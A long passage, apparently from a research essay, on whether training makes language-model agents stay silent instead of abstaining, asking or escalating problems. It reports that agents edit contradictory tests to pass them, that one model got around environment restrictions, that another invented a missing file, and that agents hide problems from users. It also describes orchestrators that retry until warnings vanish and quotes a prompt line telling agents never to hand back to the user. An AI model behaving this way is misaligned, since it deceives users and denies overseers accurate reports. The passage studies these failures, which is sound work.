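Standard training reduced abstention. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's abstention rate on the word problems fell from 30% to 8%. But the four models had not abstained much before training. Their starting rates, averaged over the three tests, were between 0 and 20%.

The unanswerable problems increased abstention by far more than the training had reduced it, and accuracy fell modestly. The largest drops, of up to ten percentage points, were on a competition with only 40 problems, which each model took eight times. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct fell from 90% to 85% on a much larger test of school maths. These figures don't separate problems a model could have solved but gave up on from problems it got wrong.

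The smallest model barely changed when 10% of its training problems were unanswerable, but when 30% were, it said "I don't know" to about 90% of unanswerable questions. This may be because it said "I don't know" so rarely that it needed many more opportunities to earn the reward by chance. Shi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The factual questions provide some evidence that a reluctance to say "I don't know" carries over from one subject to another. All the training problems were mathematical, yet standard training also made the models less likely to say "I don't know" to questions such as where all aliens live. Training with unanswerable maths problems made them more likely to say it. But the models weren't tested on similar factual questions that do have answers, and a model that says "I don't know" to 99% of the unanswerable ones may also say it too often to answerable ones.

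Unanswerable problems can be hard to identify. Shi and colleagues used another language model to alter the training problems and checked a sample by hand. About 13% of the alterations were faulty, for example because the problem could still be solved. Training on a solvable problem as if it were unanswerable rewards the model for a false alarm. The two experts who checked the sample agreed only moderately, even after discussing their differences.

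### A similar result in 2026

Liang and colleagues later trained a three-billion-parameter model to abstain and explain what information was missing. They first gave it worked examples to imitate, then used reinforcement learning on a mix of answerable and unanswerable questions. They also tried reinforcement learning on answerable questions alone.

| Version of the model | Correct answers to answerable questions | "I don't know" to answerable questions | "I don't know" to unanswerable questions |
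|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% |
| After worked examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% |
| Trained without unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% |
| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% |

If the version in the third row started from the model in the second, reinforcement learning cut abstention from 52% to 4% and nearly eliminated a well-established habit. That would be stronger evidence of extinction than the small declines in the earlier study. But it might not show what happens without a penalty, because the full training deducted a point for "I don't know" on an answerable question, and this version may have kept the deduction.

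The same version answered the most questions correctly, ten percentage points more than the fully trained model. A developer who measured only finished tasks would therefore choose the version that almost never abstains when a question has no answer, even if the developer never meant to discourage abstention.

Liang and colleagues' results also fit the idea that rare behaviour is hard to reinforce. The original model said "I don't know" to 9.4% of unanswerable questions but correctly explained what was missing in only 0.6%. Reinforcement learning without worked examples raised the rate of "I don't know" answers to 65.1%, but the rate of correct explanations to only 8.5%. With worked examples, the rate of correct explanations reached 55.1%. Explaining what is missing is also harder than saying "I don't know", so rarity may not be the only reason explanations improved so little without examples.

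Most of their test questions came from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark by Kirichenko and colleagues. Liang and colleagues summarize its main finding this way: leading models widely fail to abstain when they should. That finding describes how finished models behave but doesn't show which part of their training is responsible.

The Chinese company DeepSeek relied heavily on rewards for correct final answers when training its large model DeepSeek-R1. In all three of Liang and colleagues' tests, R1 said "I don't know" to unanswerable questions less often than DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's large models (52% against 58%, 9% against 31%, and 64% against 72%). R1 also raised fewer false alarms on the two tests that included answerable questions, as one would expect if its alarm threshold were higher. These results only suggest that the rewards made the difference, because the two models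 may differ in other ways too.

### Changing the price of a question

Berant and colleagues directly varied the penalty for asking for clarification. They trained a nine-billion-parameter model to answer short factual questions, some of them ambiguous, such as how many national basketball championships Louisville has won, which could refer to the men's or the women's team. The model could give one answer, list several, or ask a simulated user which team they meant. At the start of each conversation, the model was told how many points of accuracy, out of 100, it would lose for asking a question.

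When there was no penalty for asking questions, the trained model asked in 54.8% of conversations. It asked in 42.7% when the penalty was 2 points and 18.3% when it was 20 points, as the threshold rule predicts. The model also adjusted sensibly to penalties that were not used in training.

The model didn't always drop the right questions, though. When the price rose from 0 to 20, the best choice changed for some of the factual questions, and the model changed its choice correctly in 45% of those cases. About half of all the changes it made were correct.

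Telling a model the penalty for asking questions, without training it, worked less well. As the penalty rose, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash asked more often, in 50% of conversations instead of 24%. The newer Gemini 3 Flash asked less often, as intended, dropping from 34% to 22%.

Because the instructions stated the penalty for asking, the developers could lower it and the same model would start asking again. The model resembles workers who follow the current policy posted on the plant wall more than workers who have learned from reprimands. A model trained under a single unstated penalty would get no such notice when the penalty was lowered.

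Liang and colleagues varied the penalty for a false alarm, which in their experiment meant saying "I don't know" to an answerable question.

| Points deducted for a false alarm | "I don't know" to answerable questions | "I don't know" to unanswerable questions | Correct answers to answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.2% | 82.4% | 46.1% |
| 0.5 | 22.8% | 63.9% | 57.1% |
| 1 | 20.4% | 68.1% | 57.2% |

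The first half-point deduction reduced false alarms by 13 percentage points, but it also reduced justified abstentions by 18. Similarly, false alarms and successful warnings for US tornadoes both declined after 2011. Doubling the deduction had little further effect, and justified abstentions rose slightly, perhaps because of chance differences between training runs.

Even in the first row, where nothing is deducted for abstaining on an answerable question, a model can lose reward by stopping because it gives up the chance of a correct answer. Suppose the model would solve 60% of answerable questions if it tried, and earns 1 point for correctly abstaining and explaining why. With no deduction, it should abstain only when it thinks there is more than a 38% chance that the question has no answer. A deduction of half a point raises that threshold to 52%, and a full point raises it to 62%. The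 lost chance of a correct answer accounts for more of the 62% threshold than the deduction does.

In a third experiment, Ramrakhya and colleagues gave versions of their household robot different question budgets. The smallest budget was the minimum the robot needed to identify the right object, and the largest allowed four more questions. Each question over budget brought the 0.05 deduction. Robots with larger budgets asked more questions and completed more tasks.

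This fits the idea that penalizing questions suppresses useful ones, but the budget wasn't the only influence on how often the robot asked, since every version was also rewarded for useful questions. A robot that always asked the right question would have needed only the minimum number, so some of the extra questions may have helped only because this robot was poor at choosing them.

Reinforcement learning can also make agents ask more questions. When rewarded for useful questions, the robot asked 2.6 times the minimum number in unfamiliar rooms and completed 90% of its tasks. A version trained only to imitate examples asked 1.5 times the minimum and completed 48%.

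When Ramrakhya and colleagues rewarded only completed tasks, apart from the small penalty per step, the robot asked no questions and completed no tasks. It had probably never succeeded often enough to learn anything useful, so this result is weak evidence about whether a capable agent would learn not to ask.

### From a maths question to a long task

Abstaining on a maths question differs from escalating in a long task. The model has the whole maths problem from the start and decides once whether to answer. A coding agent may discover a contradiction after an hour's work. Besides stopping, it can ask and work on another part while it waits, or choose one interpretation and mention the choice in its final report. A model could be bad at saying "I don't know" in an exam and still use these options well, or the other way round.

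Training on finished tasks should discourage questions during a long task less than it discourages answering "I don't know" in a maths test, provided that someone answers the questions during training and the tests check whether the agent followed the answers. A question takes somebody's time, but the reply may save hours of wasted work. Answering "I don't know" interrupts nobody, but it also brings no reply that could help the model reach the correct answer.

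Long tasks also make it harder to reward a good question. Basic GRPO gives every step of an attempt the same score. If the agent asks a sensible question early on, gets a useful reply and then fails because of an unrelated error near the end, the update makes the question less likely along with everything else in the attempt. If the agent guesses the answer in another attempt and succeeds, the guess becomes more likely. Over enough attempts, the helpful question should become more likely than the guess, but so many other choices affect the result of a long task that this may take a lot of training.

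The robot experiment comes closest to a long task, because the robot had to explore a house and could ask questions as it went. But those questions were about what the user wanted. The robot never had to report that an instruction was dangerous, that a test was faulty or that the job could not be done. An agent rewarded for finishing tasks has the least reason to make those reports.

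## Whether agents stay silent because of training or because they miss the problem

A coding agent that hands over a wrong program without asking any questions may have learned to keep quiet, or it may have missed the problem. The agent whose requirements give administrators a special privilege in one place and deny it in another might never connect the two passages, or it might see that they conflict and pick one anyway. The company that deployed it might also have told it not to bother people with questions. The finished program could look the same in all three cases.

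### Telling the explanations apart

The table lists the evidence that would favour each explanation.

| Explanation | What the agent's reasoning or report would contain | What should make it ask |
|---|---|---|
| It misses the conflict | No sign that the two passages disagree | Someone pointing out the conflict |
| It notices and carries on | A remark about the conflict, or an assumption labelled as one | An easier or better-rewarded way to stop |
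| Someone told it not to ask | The same remark, perhaps with a mention of the instruction | Deleting the instruction |

*AgentHabit* (2026) classifies how agents behave on everyday tasks. When a fact is missing, an agent can ask and wait, ask while carrying on, carry on and flag its assumption, carry on without flagging it, or leave out the work that depends on the fact. An agent that flags an assumption has noticed the gap and partly escalated it, because the user can correct the assumption, though perhaps only after the work is finished. An agent that carries on without flagging its assumption may have missed the gap or noticed it and ignored it.

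In *ClarEval* (2026), which tests coding agents on ambiguous instructions, agents limited to one turn fail most often by making assumptions without flagging them. For example, an agent asked to "clean up" some data assumes this means deleting incomplete entries. In other cases, the agent recognizes that something is wrong but asks only for more details, without saying which ones, so an agent can evidently sense a problem without knowing what it is.

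Written reasoning is imperfect evidence too, because an agent can mention a requirement and then fail to act on it. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in a simulated house that correctly restated its task of putting two phones in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

Training could be the cause under any of the three explanations, because it could make an agent worse at noticing conflicts, more willing to ignore them, or more obedient when someone tells it not to ask. So showing that an agent missed a problem wouldn't rule out training as the reason it stayed silent.

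### Three hundred tasks with something missing

HiL-Bench, which Scale AI published in April 2026, is the test with the contradiction about administrators. Trinh and colleagues planted its obstacles in tasks that leading models could already do. They gave the agents a tool called ask_human, which used a language model to compare each question with a list of the task's obstacles. If the question targeted one of them, the tool returned the missing information. Otherwise it replied "irrelevant question".

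Trinh and colleagues told every agent that a knowledgeable person was available and instructed it to ask when it couldn't resolve something itself, so an instruction not to ask can't explain silence in this test.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision (the share of questions that target a real obstacle) with recall (the share of obstacles resolved by asking).

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

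Suppose a task has four obstacles and an agent asks three questions, two of which resolve a different obstacle each. Its precision is 67%, its recall is 50% and its Ask-F1 is 57%. If the agent instead asked one question that resolved one obstacle, its precision would be 100%, its recall 25% and its Ask-F1 40%.

In the next table, an agent solves a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

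| Model | Solved with full information | Solved when it had to decide whether to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Database tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
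| **Programming tasks** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |

The drop in solved tasks makes the agents look worse at asking than they were, because an agent had to resolve every obstacle to solve a task. Claude resolved 61% of the obstacles in the database tasks. If it had a 61% chance of resolving each of four obstacles, it would resolve all four in 14% of attempts. Its chance of doing so at least once in three attempts would be 36%, close to the 39% of tasks it solved.

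The GPT models asked few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex averaged one per database task, though these tasks averaged four obstacles. Reluctance alone could explain this, but a reluctant agent that recognized obstacles as well as Claude should have asked only about the most obvious ones, and so should have had higher precision than Claude. GPT-5.4 had the same precision as Claude on these tasks, 54.3%, but only about a third of Claude's recall. This suggests that GPT-5.4 was worse at recognizing obstacles, although precision also depends on how well an agent words its questions.

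Trinh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from more than 3,600 failed attempts, which a language model sorted by type. In the GPT models' database tasks, 76% to 89% of the reasoning failures came from applying a wrong belief, and having someone to ask hardly changed the pattern. But some cases don't fit this account well. In one, GPT-5.4 used a column called economic_resilience even though, according to the notes supplied with the task, it didn't exist in the live database. The model may have overlooked the note or disregarded it.

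Claude was willing to ask questions on the programming tasks but often didn't know what to ask about. The tasks had an average of 3.6 obstacles, and Claude asked 4.7 questions per task, but only about a quarter of those questions targeted an obstacle.

### When Claude knew it was stuck

On database tasks, Claude sometimes recognized that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues call an attempt an "alignment failure" when the agent pursues the wrong goal or makes up information. In 45% of Claude's alignment failures, it had clear evidence that its answer was wrong. Typically, it reasoned that the task was impossible and then submitted an empty result.

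The 45% is nine failures out of 20, all from runs in which Claude had no ask_human tool. It isn't strong evidence that Claude noticed a problem and chose to stay silent, because Claude had nobody to ask.

In the runs where Claude could ask, the figure was eight out of 20, or 40%, against 29–35% for the other models. Those eight are better evidence that Claude noticed the problem and carried on, but they are few. In the same runs, the classifier attributed 86 of Claude's failures to faulty reasoning. However, Claude was the only model that explicitly described a task as infeasible.

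Whether an agent notices an obstacle also depends on how much it inspects. Claude's recall fell from 61% to 11% when Trinh and colleagues gave it the description of each database task but no access to the database. But inspecting more doesn't always help. In the programming tasks, an agent can explore a large body of code, yet all four models resolved less than 40% of the obstacles. Trinh and colleagues think that agents in these tasks can make a confident guess from common engineering practice, so they don't recognize that anything is missing.

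### Newer models on the same test

GPT-5.5 resolved 53% of the obstacles across both kinds of task, compared with 25% for GPT-5.4, while precision stayed at 53%. If GPT-5.5 had only been more willing to ask, a larger share of its questions should have been unnecessary, so the improvement suggests that it recognizes more of the obstacles. Brooks and Correia used similar reasoning about tornado warnings, where misses and false alarms moved in opposite directions.

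By autumn 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led Scale AI's HiL-Bench leaderboard with a score of 79.67, followed by Muse Spark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. Earlier scores on this leaderboard matched the percentage of tasks solved within three attempts. If the new scores do too, the best agent now solves about 80% of the tasks, up from 24% for Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in the original comparison.

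The scores don't show what changed. Developers may have trained their models to ask, the models may have become more capable, or some may have been trained on the 200 tasks that Scale AI has made public. Whatever the reason, the failure to ask that Trinh and colleagues found in April was not a permanent feature of language models.

### Gaps that are hard to miss

If agents stayed silent only because they missed problems, an obvious gap should make them stop. *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026) tested this by withholding every fact an agent needed to change a codebase.

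| Agent | Trials in which it reported being blocked |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus in Claude Code | 8 of 8 |
| Claude Fable in Claude Code | 6 of 8 |
| Claude Sonnet in Claude Code | 2 of 8 |
| Codex CLI and opencode | None |

Two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex CLI and opencode, produced a confident but wrong change every time. Haiku, a smaller Claude model, invented the missing file in three of its eight trials. Since it created the file, Haiku probably noticed that the file was missing and carried on.

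The difference between Opus and Sonnet is probably too large to be chance, even with only eight trials each. Both ran in Claude Code, so its general instructions probably don't explain the difference, unless they vary by model. But the trials don't show whether the two models were trained differently about when to stop or just differed in their ability to recognize that they were stuck.

Liu and colleagues removed even more information. They took moments from the middle of tasks in three simulated settings (a house, a science laboratory and an online shop) and replaced the task description with "xxxx". The agent could still see what it had done so far and what it could do next. The researchers asked it to analyse the situation first and explicitly allowed it to ask for clarification.

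GPT-5.6 Sol took an action instead of asking in 81% of its responses in the house, 37% in the laboratory and 95% in the shop. Some of the models' responses acknowledged that the task was missing and proceeded anyway, while others never mentioned it and may have missed the problem. Some of the actions may have been harmless, such as opening a drawer to look inside.

Whether the agent acted depended heavily on what it had just done. In the house, GPT-5.6 Sol acted in 99.7% of responses when the next step was obvious, such as putting down a book after carrying it to a shelf, but in only 28.9% when it still had to choose an object or a destination. It was equally clear in both situations that the task was missing. Agents may therefore be most likely to stay silent when their work is going smoothly, even if they are doing the wrong work.

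### Giving the agent a way to stop

An agent that notices a problem may still need a workable way to report it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered software tests so that they contradicted the written description of the program. In the version with the most explicit contradictions, two tests required different results from the same code. An agent could pass only by violating the description, for example by editing the tests, so the researchers counted every pass as cheating.

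The instructions told the agents to stop and explain if they found a faulty test, but GPT-5 still cheated on 54% of these impossible tasks and o3, an earlier OpenAI model, on 49%. Stopping wasn't easy in practice, because the researchers required a fixed number of turns and, when a submission failed, told the agent which tests it had failed and let it try again.

The researchers then let agents that found an error in the task end their run immediately by submitting "flag_for_human_intervention". GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1, which had cheated about half the time, changed much less.

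The new option did not point to the faulty test, so GPT-5 and o3 must have been able to recognize the conflict in most of the tasks where they had been cheating. This is the clearest sign in any of these experiments that agents can notice a problem and carry on because stopping is difficult. It differs from the finding about GPT models in HiL-Bench, but the tasks differ too. An agent that keeps failing a test has a strong hint that something is wrong, whereas an undefined term in a database request may never produce an error.

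The option may also have helped the agents notice errors, by reminding them that tasks could contain some. And it made stopping unusually easy, because nobody had to answer and the agent had no more work to do. The agents' performance on solvable tasks fell slightly, which suggests that they raised some false alarms.

The result for Claude Opus 4.1 is harder to interpret. The model may have missed more of the conflicts, or it may have recognized them and finished the task anyway. Reading what it wrote before each cheating submission would help distinguish these explanations.

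Zhong and colleagues also found that the wording of instructions could greatly change how often agents cheated. On a set of short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under one of the looser instructions and 1% under an instruction to stop and explain faulty tests. With the same strict wording, o3 still cheated 33% of the time. The loosest version told the agents to pass all the tests, which is close to an order not to stop. Wording had less effect on the larger tasks, where GPT-5 cheated 54% of the time under the strict instructions and 66% under looser ones.

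### Carrying on at an obstacle

Some newer models can work for hours or days without a person's help. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), the company's earlier models stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their environment, while a model trained for long tasks often kept trying. During limited internal use, this model sometimes got around restrictions to reach its goal, and OpenAI paused access until it had added safeguards.

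An agent that tries several ways around a restriction has clearly noticed it, so this model saw the problem and carried on. Training is an obvious possible cause, since OpenAI had trained the model to persist over long tasks. But OpenAI gives no counts, and the new model was also better at finding ways around restrictions. Earlier models may have returned to the user because they had run out of ideas. If so, a more capable model would escalate less even if training had not made it less willing to ask.

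OpenAI also found that its models were worse at remembering instructions during long runs. An agent might start with a clear instruction to check before going outside its task, but no longer take it into account hours later. More training, aimed at the different skill of remembering instructions, helped the model stay within them for longer.

### Instructions to persist

Companies that build products on a model add their own instructions, which users may never see. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for developers using the model released in August 2025, offers a passage for those who want fewer clarifying questions. It includes the line "Never stop or hand back to the user when you encounter uncertainty". The agent should choose the most reasonable assumption, proceed, and document the assumption for the user afterwards. In *AgentHabit*'s terms, an agent that follows this passage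 replaces questions with flagged assumptions.

The passage was optional, and the same guide gives more careful advice elsewhere. It recommends a lower uncertainty threshold for consulting the user before making a payment than before running a search, and a lower one before deleting a file than before looking through one. This matches the threshold rule, because a wrong payment or deletion does more harm than a wasted search.

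Some developers wanted agents to ask fewer questions. Cursor, which makes a code editor, complained that GPT-5 occasionally asked users for clarification or next steps before acting, which slowed down longer tasks. It told the model to make proposed changes without asking first, since the user could reject them. That is sensible when a change is easy to undo, but the user still has to notice that the change is wrong.

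OpenAI's 2026 guidance is more specific about when to stop. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.6* advises developers to tell the model when an important ambiguity should lead to a question, and to require confirmation for purchases, destructive actions, changes to outside systems and any large expansion of the task. The suggested instructions in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2* have the agent stop only in these cases:

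- The scope of the task changes significantly.
- The agent is definitely blocked.
- The user has a decision to make.
- The next action is destructive or can't be undone.

Otherwise, the agent should keep going, make reasonable, reversible assumptions, and state them. OpenAI still wants the agent to persist rather than ask questions, but its instructions now spell out the exceptions. An agent that followed this guidance should raise the contradiction about administrators if it thought the choice was the user's to make. It could also treat the choice as a reversible assumption and mention it at the end.

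The newer guidance also covers over-asking. OpenAI warns that repeating instructions such as "ask first" can make GPT-5.6 request approval for safe actions it should just take. It also says GPT-6.2 Astra may suggest a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intention is unclear. Developers can give GPT-6.2 a tool that lets it ask a question and continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, so asking delays less of the work.

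These guides show that instructions could well explain why some agents stay silent in everyday products. They don't show how often that happens, because OpenAI doesn't report how much each instruction changes how many questions the agent asks. A company could measure this effect by running its agent on the same tasks with and without a given instruction.

### How often Claude Code asks

At least one coding agent asks for clarification fairly often in everyday use. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers about 500,000 interactive Claude Code sessions. Claude asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and its questions increased faster with complexity than users' interruptions did.

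Anthropic also had Claude classify why Claude Code stopped. The most common reasons were these:

| Reason for stopping | Share |
|---|---|
| Offering the user a choice between approaches | 35% |
| Gathering diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| Clarifying a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| Asking for missing credentials or access | 12% |
| Getting approval before acting | 11% |

Claude stops more often on more complex tasks, which Anthropic takes as a sign that it has some sense of its own uncertainty. But Anthropic admits that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and a feature called Plan Mode may also affect how often it stops.

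The figures count the questions Claude asked and leave out the problems it never raised. If the most complex tasks contained five times as many unclear points as the simplest, an agent that asked twice as often on the complex ones would ask about a smaller share of those points. HiL-Bench can measure that share because its designers planted the obstacles. For ordinary sessions, someone would have to check the finished work for wrong assumptions.

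The study also suggests that an agent can go longer without returning to its user for reasons other than new training. Between October 2025 and January 2026, Claude Code's longest uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The growth was smooth rather than jumping with each new model, so Anthropic suspects that users were trusting the agent more and giving it more ambitious tasks, and that the product was improving.

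Anthropic says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous. This could help explain how often Claude asks, but the study did not compare Claude with a version that lacked that training.

### What would show that training is the cause

None of this evidence isolates training as the cause of silence. HiL-Bench suggests that the GPT models often missed the problem, while *ImpossibleBench* suggests that GPT-5 and o3 often noticed it and carried on. But HiL-Bench compares finished models that differ in more than their rewards, and *ImpossibleBench* changes a model's options without changing its training. Trinh and colleagues separately trained a model to ask better questions, which shows that training can improve asking but not that earlier training had suppressed it.

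Liu and colleagues come closer to an answer because they followed agents through training. They trained seven models, ranging from 3 billion to 32 billion parameters, to imitate recordings of agents doing tasks. As training went on, the models generally gave less attention to the task description and more to their current observations. Attention is the weight a model gives to each part of its input when it produces the next word.

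A model that pays little attention to the description may still be using it, since it may have absorbed the information elsewhere. So the researchers also changed the task and left everything else the same. For example, an agent that had been choosing a blue product might now be asked for a red one. In most settings, the more training a model had received, the more often it still chose blue. One four-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning also came to pay little attention to the description and to keep making its old choice.

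This is some evidence that training can make an agent overlook what it was asked to do. But the researchers didn't measure whether the trained models asked fewer questions, and most of the training used imitation rather than rewards for finishing tasks. Shi and colleagues did find that models abstained less often after being rewarded only for correct answers, but those models were answering maths problems, not working through long tasks.

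A direct test would combine the two approaches. Researchers could start with an agent that already asks useful questions and train two copies of it on the same tasks, rewarding one only for finished tasks and the other for justified questions as well. They could then give both copies new tasks with hidden obstacles and someone to answer questions. If the first copy asked less than it had before training, that would show that rewarding only finished tasks can cause silence.

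Researchers could then show the trained agent the same requirements and ask it to list anything missing or contradictory. If it listed as many problems as the original agent did, training would have reduced its willingness to ask rather than its ability to notice problems. Both agents would need the same prompt, because being asked to look for problems makes them easier to find.

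## How a subagent's alarm is lost before it reaches a human

Suppose a subagent does notice the contradiction about administrators and is willing to report it. Only the user can decide which requirement is right, so the warning has to reach the user. The subagent has to include it in its message, the orchestrator has to pass it on, and the summary has to retain it. The warning can be lost at any of these steps, even if nobody has trained the agents to keep quiet.

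### Getting the problem into the message

A subagent can ask the user questions directly only if the developers give it a way to. Otherwise, it has to mention the problem in the result it returns to the orchestrator. OpenAI's *Model guidance* for GPT-5.5 tells developers of coding agents to be explicit about delegating to subagents and about when to continue or ask for help, but it doesn't say whether a subagent's question should go to the user or the orchestrator.

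The format of the result may have no place for a subagent to report a doubt. If the orchestrator accepts only a list of changed files and a note of whether the tests passed, a subagent that picked one of the two requirements can fill in both parts truthfully without mentioning the contradiction. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) describes the general problem, in which one agent commits to a decision while still unsure and the next treats it as settled. A structured field, for example, can hide uncertainty about whether its value is correct. One of OpenAI's sample instructions, for a customer service agent, asks for a list of blockers alongside the completed actions and the message to the customer. Such a field is easy to add, though an agent can still leave it empty.

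A time or token budget can also end the work before the subagent has explained the problem. In *ArcticSwarm* (2026), a research system with up to 16 subagents, a subagent normally declares its own task complete, but if it runs out of turns, the system ends the task and marks it as failed. That status shows the orchestrator that something went wrong, but not whether the cause was a contradiction, a broken tool or a slow search.

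*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) gave 11 agents simple reading, writing and searching tasks in environments with constraints, and found that hiding the true situation from the user was pervasive among all of them. The paper compares them to employees who hide bad news from a boss to avoid punishment, but the behaviour alone doesn't show that the agents had a similar motive. The agents reported to a user, so the finding may not apply to subagents that report to an orchestrator.

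### What the orchestrator does with it

An orchestrator that receives the warning may answer it without involving the user. This is often sensible, because the orchestrator has seen the main conversation and may know which requirement the user prefers. If it doesn't know, its answer is a guess, but the subagent will probably treat it as an instruction. Anyone who later reads the record will find a question and an answer, with no sign that the user still had a decision to make.

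Training could make such guesses more common. An orchestrator rewarded only for finished tasks has the same reason not to stop as the agent in the eight-attempt example. Even if its subagents reported every problem, it could still pass few of them on to a human.

Orchestrators may also be slow to seek help. In *Ask Your Advisor*, Sowietzki, Holter and colleagues (2026) had a cheaper Gemini model do the work, with a stronger one available as an adviser. When the orchestrator decided when to consult the adviser, it did so only 0.41 to 0.61 times per task on average, depending on the benchmark. Between 64% and 77% of those consultations came in the final third of the work.

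The next table shows the results on software repair tasks. The trained controller is a small separate program that decides when to consult the adviser.

| Who chose when to consult | Consultations per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser available | 0 | 18.0% |
| Orchestrator | 0.41 | 29.3% |
| Chance | 2.53 | 28.0% |
| Trained controller | 2.78 | 48.0% |

The orchestrator gained about as much from an average of 0.41 consultations as the system did from 2.53 at random moments. The orchestrator seems to have chosen useful moments to consult, but too few of them. But the adviser was another model, and the orchestrator might treat a human differently.

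An agent can also receive a message and not act on it. In 58% of the software repair tasks that the system with the trained controller failed, the main fault was that the cheaper model didn't act on advice from a stronger model. A subagent's warning might be ignored even more often, though the experiment didn't test this.

In debates between agents, a correct objection often loses to a majority. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found that agents who started with the correct answer but were outnumbered failed to change the group's answer in 13.5% of debates and succeeded in 5.8%. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made these defeats more common and didn't significantly reduce the overall failure rate. Groups of seven also failed more often after an agent had abstained. An orchestrator that receives six confident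 results and one complaint is in a similar position, but the agents in this study debated as equals, with no orchestrator dividing up a larger job.

### Retrying until nobody complains

An orchestrator can suppress an alarm by retrying the task. Suppose each subagent that receives the contradictory requirements has a 0.7 probability of reporting them, independently of the others. The orchestrator treats a report as a failed attempt and tries up to five subagents, stopping when one returns a program without reporting the problem. The probability that all five report the problem is 0.7⁵, or about 17%, so the orchestrator gets a program with no warning about 83% of the time.

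| Chance that each subagent reports the problem | Silent result after one attempt | Within three attempts | Within five attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 97% |
| 70% | 30% | 66% | 83% |
| 90% | 10% | 27% | 41% |
| 99% | 1% | 3% | 5% |

These numbers are invented and don't describe any real system. The effect doesn't require subagents to learn anything or be reluctant to report. With five attempts, each subagent would have to report the problem 93% of the time to keep the chance of at least one silent result at 30%.

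Real subagents are unlikely to be independent, because they are often copies of the same model with the same instructions. Suppose half of all contradictions are obvious, and each subagent reports them 95% of the time, while the other half are subtle and are reported 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but five attempts produce at least one silent result about 60% of the time. If every copy reacted identically to a given contradiction, retrying would make no difference. The 83% for independent subagents is therefore the highest rate of silent results that plain retrying can produce at an average of 70%. An orchestrator that rewords the task to steer the next subagent around the problem could exceed that rate.

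Retrying is reasonable when a subagent fails because a website timed out, but throwing away the earlier reports is a mistake. Suppose one task in 20 contains a contradiction, and subagents wrongly report a contradiction in 10% of sound tasks. If four subagents report a contradiction and the fifth does not, the probability that the contradiction is real is about 98%. Someone who sees only the fifth result, and thinks it is the first, would estimate the probability at about 2%.

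A manager can reassign an inspection until somebody approves the part, just as an orchestrator can reassign a task to new subagents. But if four inspectors refuse before a fifth approves, those four may talk to one another, complain to someone else or remember the episode when the part breaks. A subagent that starts without the history of the main conversation doesn't know that others refused before it. The manager also probably knows that he is overriding refusals, whereas an orchestrator might be following a retry routine that a developer wrote for unreliable tools. In either case, the customer sees only the approval.

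### Summaries that drop the doubt

An orchestrator that keeps the warning still has to put it into words for the next agent or the user. *Facts Without Rules* (2026) finds that when agents hand over work in short summaries, the summaries keep the facts but weaken or drop the rules for using them. The next agent can't see the original transcript, so it can't recover what the summary left out. For example, an agent might report that the administrators' page is finished but leave out that nobody should release it until the user has confirmed the privilege.

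*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested how wording affects an instruction to stop. A second model checked the handovers for loss. It found none when agents received the blocker directly, but it found a loss in 28% of 120 cases when the summary put a deadline before the blocker. The rate was also 28% when the summary left an unresolved approval to the next agent, a wording that can turn a named person's duty into an optional check. The researchers chose these wordings, so the experiment doesn't show how often orchestrators use them.

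Losses of this size compound. If each summary independently had a 72% chance of keeping a warning, the warning would remain after two summaries about half the time and after three about 37% of the time. An orchestrator that is itself a subagent adds another summary to the chain.

Long tasks add more summaries. When an agent runs out of context, it can summarize its work and continue from the summary, a process called compaction. OpenAI advises developers to preserve unresolved blockers when they use it. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) found that only a small share of the summaries agents wrote for themselves contained statements about permissions or requirements that the record contradicted. But a summary that leaves out the contradiction about administrators makes no false statement, so this count would miss it.

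### How often messages go missing

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) sorts the failures of seven multi-agent systems into 14 types, called the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). Across 1,642 recorded runs, agents failed to ask for clarification in 6.8% of the failures, ignored another agent's input in 1.9% and withheld information in 0.85%.

One of their examples combines two of these types. A "Phone Agent" didn't tell its supervisor, another agent, what kind of username a login required. The supervisor didn't ask, and marked the task as failed after several attempts. A question from either agent might have saved the task.

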